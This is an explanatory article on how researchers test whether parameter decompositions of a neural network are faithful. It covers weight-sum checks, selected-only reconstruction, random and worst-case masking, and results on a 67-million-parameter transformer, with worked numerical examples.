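# Testing whether a parameter decomposition of a neural network is faithful: reconstruction and ablation checks

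## What a parameter decomposition claims about a network

A parameter decomposition describes a trained neural network as a sum of many simple parts, with a rule that picks out the few parts the network needs to produce its output for each input. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers from the numbers inside them. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the approach in January 2025, and several of them have since developed it at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The same researchers have produced most of the published evidence on whether these decompositions are correct.

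### Weights and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by one or more weight matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the lists of numbers passed between layers, change with every input. A language model works on tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position in a text it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The language models discussed here are transformers. They alternate attention layers, which move information between positions, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately.

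Much interpretability work studies a network's activations. The best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder, is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People can often recognise those directions as topics or grammatical roles. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network trained to imitate the input-output behaviour of an MLP layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) objects that learned dictionaries of this kind leave significant reconstruction errors and do not seem to settle on one canonical set of units. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) starts from another problem, that finding a feature in the activations does not show which weights create or use it. Lee Sharkey, one of the originators of parameter decomposition, described the contrast between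 weights and activations as one between computations and their results in a podcast interview, AXRP's *41* (2025).

Gradient descent (the training procedure) stores what a network learns in its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms, but it is difficult to divide them into the right pieces. Braun and colleagues concede that a neuron-by-neuron account would be perfectly accurate, but it would be needlessly long, and single neurons often serve several unrelated purposes. They imagine a network with one mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism might involve neurons in several layers, but it would still correspond to a single direction in parameter space, where each point represents a full set of weights. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output on a prompt that calls for the fact, while setting them to zero along it should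 make no difference on any other prompt.

### Subcomponents, components and the remainder

The basic part in the current methods is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of a write vector u and a read vector v. Its entry in row i and column j is u_i times v_j. Multiplying an input x by this matrix gives (v · x)u, which is the fixed vector u scaled by a number that measures how far x points along v. If v = (1, 0) and u = (2, 3), the input (4, 7) gives 4 × (2, 3) = (8, 12), and the input (0, 7) gives zero. Deleting the matrix from the network would therefore have no effect when the input is (0, 7), but it would change the network's output when the input is (4, 7), unless later layers cancelled or discarded the result.

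A subcomponent is a rank-one matrix of this kind that forms one part of a weight matrix. The decomposition of a weight matrix W is then

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ + Δ

where C is the number of subcomponents and Δ is the remainder, the difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents. (The papers call it the Δ-component.) C may exceed the number of rows and columns, because networks appear to pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition.

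A mechanism may need more than one subcomponent, sometimes from several matrices at once. A component is a group of subcomponents treated as one mechanism. In the most recent method, a clustering procedure forms the groups after the decomposition is finished. It merges subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions whenever the merger shortens the overall description. The method's developers seldom used the groups because they found they could interpret most subcomponents individually, and the published tests are run on subcomponents rather than groups.

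Any matrix of rank two or more can be split into rank-one parts in infinitely many ways. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of a part that copies the horizontal coordinate and a part that copies the vertical one, but any other pair of perpendicular directions works too. Cao and colleagues note that the weights alone do not determine which split matches the mechanisms a model uses on real data. An exact sum is by itself only weak evidence that a decomposition has found those mechanisms, and the rest of the claim is about what happens on particular inputs.

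### Causal importance and masks

Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 0 means that it should be possible to remove some or all of the subcomponent at that position without changing the output. A value of 1 means that removing any of it changes the output. This definition comes from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). Measuring importance directly was intractable, so they trained a tiny network for each subcomponent to predict it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced these networks with one eight-layer transformer, which takes in the activations arriving at every weight matrix and outputs an importance for every subcomponent. From the dimensions they give, this predictor has roughly 500 million parameters, several times as many as the network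 it helps to describe. Because the importances in their results are predictions, a test that uses them tests both the predictor and the subcomponents.

A subcomponent can respond strongly to an input without being important for the prediction. Its read vector may match the activations closely, but its output has no effect on the prediction if a later layer suppresses it.

To test a set of importances, researchers rerun the network with each subcomponent multiplied by a mask m, where 1 keeps it and 0 removes it. The usual word for removal, whether full or partial, is ablation. The permitted masks for a subcomponent run from its causal importance up to 1:

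m = g + (1 − g)r, with r any number from 0 to 1.

If a subcomponent has importance g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, its mask is m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and it operates at 60 per cent of its normal strength. Setting r = 0 gives the lowest permitted mask, 0.2, and r = 1 restores the subcomponent in full. When g = 1, the mask is 1 for any r. When g = 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent can be removed to any degree. This case includes the remainder, whose importance is 0 by definition. Masks can differ between token positions, so in a test run the network may in effect apply different weight matrices to different words of the same sentence.

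Two measures show how much masking changes a network's output. KL divergence compares the original network's next-token probabilities, p, with the masked network's, q. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If the original gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the masked network gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. Cross-entropy compares a network's predictions with the text. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A masked network could match the original's cross-entropy by predicting better in some places and worse in others, but the KL divergence would still be above 0 in those places.

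### Four properties

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) consider a set of parts a strong candidate for the network's mechanisms if it has four properties. They train the subcomponents towards all four at once, by gradient descent on a weighted sum of penalties. The tests therefore closely resemble the training objectives, and are sometimes identical to them.

The parts should be parameter-faithful, meaning they sum to the original weights. If we count the remainder (the original weights minus the sum of the other parts) as a part, this is true by construction. The open questions are then how large the remainder is and whether it contributes to the network's computation.

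The subcomponents should also be minimal, meaning that as few of them as possible should be causally important on any one input. L0 measures this as the average number of subcomponents with non-zero causal importance per token position.

In work on parameter decomposition, a decomposition is mechanistically faithful if every set of parts that includes the important ones gives the original output. In the two 2025 methods, "faithfulness" means only that the parts' weights sum to the original network's weights. Older work on circuits uses the word for a match in behaviour, which is weaker than a match in weights because, as Braun and colleagues point out, different weights can produce the same behaviour.

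The parts should also be simple, with as little computational machinery in each as possible. Otherwise, one could call the whole network a single part. The restriction to rank one rules this out but does not guarantee simplicity, because two unrelated mechanisms can sum to a rank-one matrix. The 2026 team saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to have one role when the activations pointed along its read vector and an unrelated role when they pointed the opposite way. They added a penalty that is larger for one frequently important subcomponent than for two that divide its role between them, but they say they do not know whether it is the best choice.

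### The condition over all masks

The central claim is the one about mechanistic faithfulness, and the mask formula makes it exact. Write W for the original weights, W′(r) for the weights after masking, and f(x | W) for the network's output on input x. Then

for every r: f(x | W′(r)) ≈ f(x | W)

where r now stands for a whole list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each subcomponent and each remainder at each position. Setting them all to 1 gives back the original network. Setting them all to 0 removes as much as the importances permit. The claim covers both of these and every combination in between. In Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account of the 2026 work for general readers, the example is the fact that Paris is the capital of France: on prompts that do not need it, the weights that encode it should be removable without harm, and leaving them in should do no harm either.

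The condition over all masks is stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when all the unimportant parts are removed together. Suppose one part raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only the first lowers the score by 3. If joint removal were the only requirement, both parts could count as unimportant. Under the condition over all masks, both must count as important, which seems right because each contributes to the computation even though their contributions happen to cancel.

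Nobody can check the condition exhaustively, because even one unimportant subcomponent has infinitely many possible values of r, and a language model has thousands of subcomponents at each position. Their effects combine through nonlinear layers, so small errors at some masks do not guarantee small errors at the masks between them. Researchers therefore choose some masks, run the network with them and measure the error. A large error at any permitted mask is a counterexample, while many small errors are evidence that the condition holds for masks like the ones tested. The definition also sets no threshold for how close two outputs must be to count as approximately equal (≈).

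### From gradient attributions to worst-case masks

Since 2025, researchers have changed how they decide which parts to remove. In Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, January 2025), Braun and colleagues estimated each part's importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in the weights. They summed the k parts with the highest estimates and trained the sum to reproduce the original output. Each part was as large as the network, so the method took a lot of computation. It also required choosing k in advance, and gradient estimates are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part entirely. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, June 2025) introduced rank-one subcomponents, causal importances that are learned, and masks drawn at random from the permitted range. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025)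 extended SPD to transformers and tested it on GPT-2-small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, but used only two sentences as data. AdVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, 2026) keeps the random masks and adds an optimizer that searches for the permitted masks that damage the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it after finding that decompositions trained only on random masks could fail badly under masks found by such a search.

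Cao and colleagues, an outside group at the University of Florida, instead train the parts of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output. They leave out VPD's ablation losses, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. This let them decompose single matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters.

### The 67-million-parameter language model

The main test results for a whole language model come from a small transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. The VPD team trained it themselves on an uncopyrighted subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its cross-entropy on held-out text is 2.71, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about one in fifteen.

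The decomposition covers 24 matrices, six in each layer: the query, key, value and output matrices of attention, and the up- and down-projections of the MLP. Together they hold about 28 million parameters. The decomposition leaves out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. It allots each layer 9,728 subcomponents, from 512 for a query or key matrix to 3,584 for an MLP down-projection. Query and key matrices are 768 by 768, so 512 rank-one subcomponents can sum exactly to one only if its rank is 512 or lower. Otherwise, the remainder has to hold the difference.

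Most of the subcomponents were unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent alive if its average causal importance at the end of training is above one millionth, and about a quarter meet that threshold.

| Layer | Subcomponents provided | Alive | L0 (average per position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
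| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

For a typical position in a text, the claim is that about 205 subcomponents, 2.1 per cent of those alive, are enough to produce the network's prediction, and that the other 9,767 may be present, absent or partly present in any combination. Even if each of these can only be fully on or off, a single position in one text has 2^9,767 possible combinations, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

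## Checking that the parts add up to the weights and reproduce the output

The quickest way to test a decomposition is to add up its parts and compare the sum with the original weights, which requires no data. Switching off some parts and comparing the network's predictions with the original ones takes only slightly longer, because it requires just one extra run of the network on each text. Both tests can expose a bad decomposition, but it is easy to construct a worthless one that passes both.

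### Comparing the summed parts with the weights

The weight check takes the difference between each original weight and the matching entry in the sum of the subcomponents, squares it, and averages the squares over all the weights:

weight error = (1/N) Σ (W_ij − S_ij)²

where S is the sum of a matrix's subcomponents and N is the number of weights in all the decomposed matrices. If an original weight is 0.30 and the subcomponents add up to 0.28 at that position, the squared difference is 0.0004. Braun and colleagues used this average as a training penalty in APD, and SPD and VPD both kept it.

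The check leaves out VPD's remainder because including it would make the sum exact however poor the subcomponents were. The remainder's size matters because its rank can be well above one, so it could hold much more complicated computations than any subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues say the ablation losses should in theory prevent this, since those losses mask the remainder too. They added the weight penalty because the losses are imperfect in practice.

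For the 67-million-parameter model, they first trained the subcomponents on the weight error alone for 400 steps, then ran the main training for 400,000 steps. The final weight error was 0.0000024. Its square root, about 0.0015, is the typical difference per weight. They multiplied the error by ten million in the training loss, so it accounted for 24.0 of the final total of 24.62. For other models, they advise raising this multiplier by factors of ten until removing the remainder has a negligible effect on the output.

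The average error over 28 million weights is a poor guide to how much the errors change the output. Suppose a network computes a number by multiplying 768 inputs by their weights and adding the results, and each weight is too high by 0.0015. If all the inputs are 1, the result is too high by 1.15. If half are 1 and half are −1, the same weight errors cancel and the result is correct.

A low weight error also does not mean that the subcomponents people use to explain the network account for its weights, because the sum includes every subcomponent, alive or not. In the query matrix of layer 1, only 15 of the 512 subcomponents are alive. Each is a rank-one matrix, so their sum has rank at most 15. A trained 768 by 768 matrix normally has a much higher rank, so much of the match there probably comes from the other 497 subcomponents, which are almost never important. These would then be supplying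 weights that the live subcomponents leave out, as the remainder does, but without counting towards the remainder's size.

### Why an exact sum is weak evidence

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method from linear algebra, passes the weight check perfectly on any matrix. It writes the matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the read vectors v have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, the write vectors u are too, and each number σ (a singular value) gives the strength of its part. The number of terms equals the rank of the matrix. If we keep only the k strongest terms, no other sum of k rank-one matrices comes closer to W in squared error. On the weight check alone, a trained decomposition could therefore never beat SVD with the same number of parts.

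SVD uses only the matrix, so it would give the same parts for two networks that contained the same matrix but used it for different purposes. It also cannot return more parts than the matrix's rank, and the parts' read vectors must be orthogonal. Decomposing a network that stores features in superposition requires both more parts and non-orthogonal read vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues liken VPD to an SVD without these limits, in which a part's effects on the rest of the network help determine the split.

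Some interpretability methods start from SVD. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies it to a transformer's attention and MLP matrices, then learns a mask between 0 and 1 for each singular direction while the model's weights stay frozen. The parts add up to the weights before any learning, so the evidence that a direction matters has to come from the masks.

An arbitrary choice of parts can also pass the sum check. Take the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 2), and let the first part have rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Adding a leftover part with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 1) makes the sum exact. The leftover has rank two, but SVD can split it into two rank-one parts, so restricting the parts to rank one does not rule out arbitrary choices. Penalizing the remainder does not help either, because the leftover is now among the ordinary parts and the remainder is zero.

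If the parts pass this check, together they are the original network rather than a substitute that behaves like it. Masking then removes pieces of the original weights and adds nothing else. If the check fails, the parts don't account for some of the weights, and an explanation based on the parts may omit what those weights compute.

### Rerunning the network with some parts off

The simplest output check keeps every subcomponent at full strength and removes only the remainder. In the 67-million-parameter model, this raises cross-entropy on held-out text from 2.71 to 2.72, so the remainder contributes very little while everything else is present. However, any other set of subcomponents with the same sum would give the same output, so this check only tests the sum again and can't show whether the weights were split correctly.

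Selected-only reconstruction does depend on the split. It keeps the subcomponents that the predictor marks as important at each position and removes the others, along with the remainder. Importances can be fractions, so there is more than one way to do this. We can use the importances themselves as masks, so that a subcomponent with importance 0.3 runs at 30 per cent of its strength. Or we can round, turning a subcomponent fully on if its importance is above some threshold and fully off otherwise. The same subcomponent would then be fully on with a threshold of 0.1 and off with a threshold of 0.5.

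Bushnaq and colleagues report the following results, all without the remainder. The last column puts the cross-entropies on a more meaningful scale, which the next subsection explains.

| Masks | Cross-entropy | Increase | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | – | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Random permitted masks | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
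| On if importance is above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| On if importance is above 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
| On if importance is above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

With the importances as masks, the increase of 0.28 means the probability of the correct next token falls by about a quarter (as a geometric average). The network still predicts fairly well, considering that this run keeps an average of 205 of nearly 10,000 subcomponents per position. The team also generated text from the network under various masks and judged it similar to the original network's text in most cases. But the removed subcomponents clearly affect the predictions, although according to the decomposition they should make no difference.

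Only two of the selected-only runs test that claim directly. One uses the importances as masks, which puts every subcomponent at the bottom of its permitted range. The other rounds with a threshold of 0, which also stays within the permitted range because it removes only subcomponents with importance 0 and keeps the rest at full strength. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 also remove subcomponents that the predictor marked as partly necessary, so an error in those runs does not contradict the decomposition. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the cross-entropy, so Bushnaq and colleagues ignore importances below 0.1 when they assess how interpretable the subcomponents are.

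Random masks give a lower error than any of the selected-only runs because they leave the unimportant parts partly on.

A decomposition can get a perfect selected-only score by selecting every subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in their 2025 SPD paper that a predictor trained only to preserve the output could assign an importance of 1 to every subcomponent on every input. Masking would then remove nothing, and the output would be correct as long as the subcomponents added up to the weights. They therefore penalise importances above 0, and for the same reason a selected-only error means little without its L0.

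A decomposition can closely match the network's output and still differ from it in earlier layers, since different computations can produce the same output. In some of their APD experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained some of the hidden activations to match. For the 67-million-parameter model, the VPD team reports a mean squared error in the hidden activations of 0.85 with the importances as masks and 0.41 with random masks. These values are hard to judge without knowing how large the activations usually are, but the two kinds of mask rank in the same order here as they do by cross-entropy.

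### Pretraining compute recovered

An increase of 0.28 in cross-entropy is hard to judge on its own. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing the altered network with a language model that had less training. This was meant to replace an older score, on which 0 per cent is the loss after zeroing the activations and 100 per cent is the original loss. Zeroing does so much harm that even poor reconstructions score well. One of their autoencoders scored 98.2 per cent on the older scale, but it raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

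Bushnaq and colleagues compute the percentage from the original network's training curve. They find the point in training at which the original network had the same cross-entropy on held-out text as the masked network, and report the share of total training compute used by then. Training ran for 100,000 steps of equal size, so 1% of the compute is 1,000 steps. With the importances as masks, the masked network predicts about as well as the original did at step 9,400.

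A cross-entropy difference of 0.01 can reduce the score to 82.4 per cent because language models improve quickly at first and then very slowly. The original network reached 2.72 at about step 82,400 and took the remaining 17,600 steps to reach 2.71. The table implies that the earlier fall from 2.95 to 2.94 took only about 500 steps, from about step 11,300 to step 11,800. An extra error of 0.01 therefore lowers the score by 17.6 percentage points near the top of the scale but by only half a point further down. The published cross-entropies are rounded to two decimal places, so the true gap between the original network and the network without its remainder could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.02.

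How good the results look depends heavily on the scale. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a cross-entropy of 10.83. On a scale where that is 0 per cent and the original network is 100 per cent, the run with importances as masks scores about 97 per cent. On the compute scale, the same run scores 9.4 per cent. Neither number measures the share of the network's mechanisms that the decomposition has found. A network that has lost some of its weights could easily have the same average loss as one that is a tenth of the way through training, but make different mistakes.

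Gao and colleagues describe their metric as the relative compute needed to train a model with a comparable loss. The percentages probably also overstate this compute, because they come from the curve of a longer run. The learning rate (the size of each training update) fell gradually over all 100,000 steps of that run. Networks usually improve as it falls, so a run designed to stop early, with a faster decline, would probably reach a cross-entropy of 2.99 before step 9,400.

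### A lookup table that passes both checks

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe a decomposition that passes the weight check and selected-only reconstruction but has no connection to how the network works. For each training input x, it includes an invented low-rank part that gives the same output on x as the original network. This part has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One more part, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the invented parts, has an importance of 0 on every input.

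It is easy to build one for a very small network. Suppose the whole network is the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), which doubles the first number in its input and triples the second. The training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the correct outputs are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). These four parts form a lookup table:

| Part | Rows of the matrix | Important on | Output on that input |
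|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 0) and (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| C | (1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Leftover | (−1, −1) and (−1.5, −1.5) | no input | – |

All four parts have rank one, and they add up exactly to the original matrix. On each training input, the single important part gives the correct output by itself. The decomposition therefore has zero weight error, zero selected-only error and only one important part per input. But A and B alone already add up to the matrix, and in that two-part decomposition both are important on (1, 1). C is unnecessary, and the leftover part exists only to cancel it. On a new input such as (1, 2), no single part produces the correct output, (2, 6).

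This decomposition fails the stricter condition, which requires the output to stay correct under every permitted mask. C and the leftover part are both unimportant on the input (1, 0), so a permitted mask may keep C and remove the leftover. A and C together then give (3, 1.5) instead of the correct output (2, 0).

The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model could not have become a complete lookup table, because it was trained on about 13 billion token positions and had only 38,912 subcomponents to assign to them. A lookup table would also fail on text outside the training set, and the published cross-entropies were measured on held-out text. A partial lookup table would be harder to detect.

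Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional plane of activations to the next layer unchanged. Two subcomponents are enough to do this, and both are important for most inputs. A decomposition could instead use 18 subcomponents, each copying only the part of the activation that lies along one line in the plane, with the lines 10 degrees apart. It could then mark only the subcomponent whose line is closest to the current activation as important. No activation is more than 5 degrees from the nearest line, so that subcomponent reproduces it with an error of at most 9 per cent of its length. This works on new inputs too, and each input has one important subcomponent instead of two. By the measures so far, the second decomposition is more minimal and only slightly less accurate, although nothing in the network corresponds to the 18 lines.

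The 18 subcomponents add up to nine times the original mechanism, so the decomposition also needs leftover parts that subtract eight times the mechanism to match the original weights. Selected-only reconstruction never turns those parts on. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that, with this sort of splitting, using the importances as masks would still reconstruct the output well, but random or worst-case masks would turn many of the specialised subcomponents back on and ruin the reconstruction. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active unit at a time and have no interesting structure.

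For the same reason, VPD does not include selected-only error in its training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training on this error makes almost perfect selected-only reconstruction trivial to achieve, and they report that this happens in practice. The lower error would not mean that the decomposition had captured more of the network's computation. A good selected-only score is therefore weak evidence for any method that trains on it directly, as APD does. VPD's scores are worse than they could be, but they are more informative because they are less likely to result from the optimizer inventing parts.

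### What a failure can mean

One check runs the network with every subcomponent on and only the remainder removed. This run does not use the importances, so if the network performs badly, the sum of the subcomponents must be missing some weights that the network needs. The VPD decomposition does well on this check.

A selected-only failure has more possible causes. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction "necessary (though not sufficient)" for mechanistic faithfulness, and say that a decomposition that fails to reproduce the network's behaviour has either missed important mechanisms or identified spurious ones. The rise from 2.71 to 2.99 could be a sign of this, but it could also come from the balance between accuracy and minimality in training. If a subcomponent improves the predictions only slightly, using it may increase the minimality penalty more than it reduces the output error,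 and training will then push its importance towards 0. At the end of training, the importance penalty contributed 0.22 to the loss and the two ablation penalties contributed 0.41, so the pressure to drop small contributions was substantial. Many small omissions could add up to an increase of 0.28 even if the subcomponents contain every mechanism. A weaker penalty would probably give a lower error and a higher L0. Finding out how much of the gap is due to this balance would require comparing several decompositions with different penalties.

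The importance predictor can also cause error. If it assigns low importance to a subcomponent that the network needs on some input, the output will be reproduced less accurately on that input, however well the subcomponents match the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a more sophisticated predictor would be more accurate, in which case some of the selected-only error would disappear without any change to the subcomponents.

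## Removing unimportant parts at random

The lookup table fails when one of its unimportant parts stays on while the part that cancels it is off. Researchers can find such faults without knowing where to look by setting each unimportant part to a random strength, running the network, and checking whether the output changes. The papers call this stochastic masking. The researchers who introduced parameter decomposition first used an early version only to validate finished decompositions. In their 2025 SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues credit Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked with them on APD, with the idea of using it during training.

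### From random numbers to a score

The test first runs the original network normally to get the next-token probabilities to compare against and the activations from which the predictor computes the importances. It then draws a number r uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and each remainder at each position. The formula m = g + (1 − g)r converts each r into a mask m.

The masked parts add up to a new matrix at each position, and the network runs again with these matrices. The score is the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. With S draws per text, it is

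random-mask error = (1/S) Σ D(f(x | W), f(x | W′(r_s)))

where D is the KL divergence and the sum runs over the draws r₁ to r_S.

Extra draws make the estimate less noisy but do not change the quantity it estimates. SPD and VPD both train with one draw (S = 1), and Bushnaq and colleagues found that more draws made little difference to VPD's training. Each training step covered 64 texts of 512 tokens, so one draw per text gave 32,768 positions with their own masks, and the next step added more. Extra draws are more useful for a claim about a single prompt, where there is no other text to average over.

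For the 67-million-parameter model, the random-mask error was 0.238 on evaluation text and 0.242 at the last training step, so the decomposition does about as well on unfamiliar text as on its training text. Both values are somewhat higher than the 0.19 in the earlier example, where an 80–20 prediction became 50–50.

### Two parts that cancel

Suppose two parts both have importance 0 on some input, and one adds 10 to a number in the output while the other subtracts 10. (The numbers here and below are illustrative.) Removing both parts changes nothing, so selected-only reconstruction is perfect. But if the parts are scaled by independent random masks m₁ and m₂, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, together they contribute 10m₁ − 10m₂ instead of 0. Each mask has a variance of 1/12, so the error has a variance of 100/12 + 100/12, or about 16.7, and a root-mean-square size of about 4.1.

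One draw is usually enough to notice the problem, because 81 per cent of draws give an error larger than 1. The chance that five draws in a row each give an error of 1 or less is about 1 in 4,000.

If masks could only be 0 or 1, the same pair would give an error of 10 half the time and no error otherwise, for a root-mean-square error of 7.1. On/off masks would therefore expose this fault even more strongly. Partial removal is included because some parts affect the output only at intermediate strengths. Suppose a number inside the network would be −1 without a certain part, the part adds 2 to it, and later layers take the absolute value. The result is 1 with the part fully on or fully off, but 0 with it at half strength. The part contributes to the computation by flipping the number's sign, but no on/off test of that part alone would show this.

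Continuous masks also make training easier. A small change in a subcomponent's importance produces a small change in its mask, so gradient descent can adjust the importance. A subcomponent with importance 0 is almost never completely off, so it still receives a training signal and can recover if the predictor has marked it unimportant by mistake. In APD, only the k parts with the highest attributions received this signal on each input.

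### Masking one matrix, all of them or a random subset

A test of the 67-million-parameter model can mask all 24 decomposed matrices at once, or one at a time while the other 23 keep their original weights. The two methods reveal different faults.

If the parts that contribute +10 and −10 are in different matrices, masking only one matrix gives an error of 10(1 − m), which has a root-mean-square size of 5.8, compared with 4.1 from masking both. For backup mechanisms, masking both matrices is the stricter test. Suppose two parts in different matrices each contribute 1 to a total, and later layers cap the total at 1. Removing either part alone has no effect, so a decomposition that marks both as unimportant passes when the test masks one matrix at a time. Masking both matrices together brings the total below 1 in half of all draws.

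SPD trains with two losses. The first masks every matrix at once, which makes it noisy because every subcomponent in the network has a random mask. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a second loss that masks one matrix at a time, though it needs a separate run for every matrix. Training with both losses worked better than with either alone, which they later attributed to the wider variety of removals the two cover together.

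VPD gets a similar variety from one run. At each position, it picks a random whole number from 1 to 24 and masks that many randomly chosen matrices. On average it masks 12.5 matrices, and it masks all 24 at about 4 per cent of positions. The error of 0.238 was measured this way, so the error would probably be higher if every matrix were masked at every position.

Even so, 0.238 is already more than the 0.13 by which random masks raised cross-entropy in the earlier table. The runs differed somewhat, since the cross-entropy runs also left out the remainder, but a gap in this direction is normal because better predictions in some places can lower cross-entropy but not KL divergence.

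### Why splitting a mechanism does not pay

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are prone to feature splitting. Given a larger dictionary, they replace a general feature with several that each apply in fewer contexts. A parameter decomposition could improve its minimality in the same way, as in the earlier example where 18 subcomponents copied a plane of activations that two could have copied.

To see how random masks discourage this, take a mechanism with an output of 1 and replace it with ten identical copies, each with an output of 1. The remainder must then contribute −9 to keep the sum correct. Suppose the predictor marks one copy as important and the other nine as unimportant. The parts add up to 10 − 9 = 1, and the selected copy gives exactly 1 by itself, so the decomposition passes both the weight check and selected-only reconstruction. With random masks, the output is

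1 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₉) − 9m_Δ

where m₁ to m₉ are the masks of the unimportant copies and m_Δ is the remainder's mask. The average output is still correct, at 1 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 1. But the nine copies contribute a variance of 9/12 and the remainder contributes 81/12, which makes 7.5 in total. The error therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.7, although the correct output is only 1.

The error grows with the number of copies. With N copies, its standard deviation is √(N(N − 1)/12), which is 0.4 for two copies and 29 for a hundred. Most of this comes from the remainder, because a single mask controls its whole contribution. If nine separate parts contributing −1 each replaced the remainder, the standard deviation for ten copies would fall from 2.7 to 1.2, but it would still grow with the number of copies.

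Specialised parts would improve minimality, but identical copies would not, since one part is important either way. Random masks penalise specialised parts too. In the plane example, the masks partly turn on the 17 unimportant subcomponents and the leftover parts that cancel them, giving a root-mean-square error of about 2.4 times the activation's length.

A mechanism can also be split into ten parts that each output 0.1. These outputs add up to 1 without any cancellation, so random masks cause no error as long as all ten parts count as important. But then ten parts count as important instead of one whenever the network uses the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument about a subcomponent split in two. Both halves would still be needed, so the importance penalty would go up.

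The argument is weaker for mechanisms with small effects. The error from redundant copies is proportional to the mechanism's output, so splitting a very weak mechanism might increase the reconstruction loss by less than it reduces the importance penalties.

### Giving the decomposition more room

To test whether splitting happens in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues trained four decompositions of the 67-million-parameter model, with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many available subcomponents as the main one (roughly 19,000 to 156,000). In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction error also stayed about the same, so a trade-off with either doesn't explain the flat count.

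They compared these runs with transcoders that had 4k and 32k latents (learned units). Some were per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP, and others were cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. In both types, most latents were live, meaning in use, and the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to the total.

A larger dictionary might simply contain features that the smaller one had no room for. To check, the team compared the output directions of latents in small and large transcoders, and the write vectors of subcomponents in small and large decompositions. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They found that 57.0 per cent of the latents in the 4k per-layer transcoder had more than one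 match in the 32k version, while only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the half-size decomposition had more than one match in the largest.

The 2.7 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because VPD runs don't match one another well. When the team repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a write vector and its best match in another run was 0.48, below the cut-off of 0.5. A subcomponent that may have no match in the larger decomposition is unlikely to have two, even if it has been split.

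The flat count is better evidence, though it is not clear exactly what it includes. The main decomposition has 9,972 live subcomponents under the other definition, which requires an average importance above one millionth. Importance cannot exceed 1, so each of these must have non-zero importance more than once per million tokens on average. A count of 6,500 to 7,000 must therefore leave some of them out. It may cover only the MLP matrices, which the transcoders replace, or use a stricter cut-off for being active.

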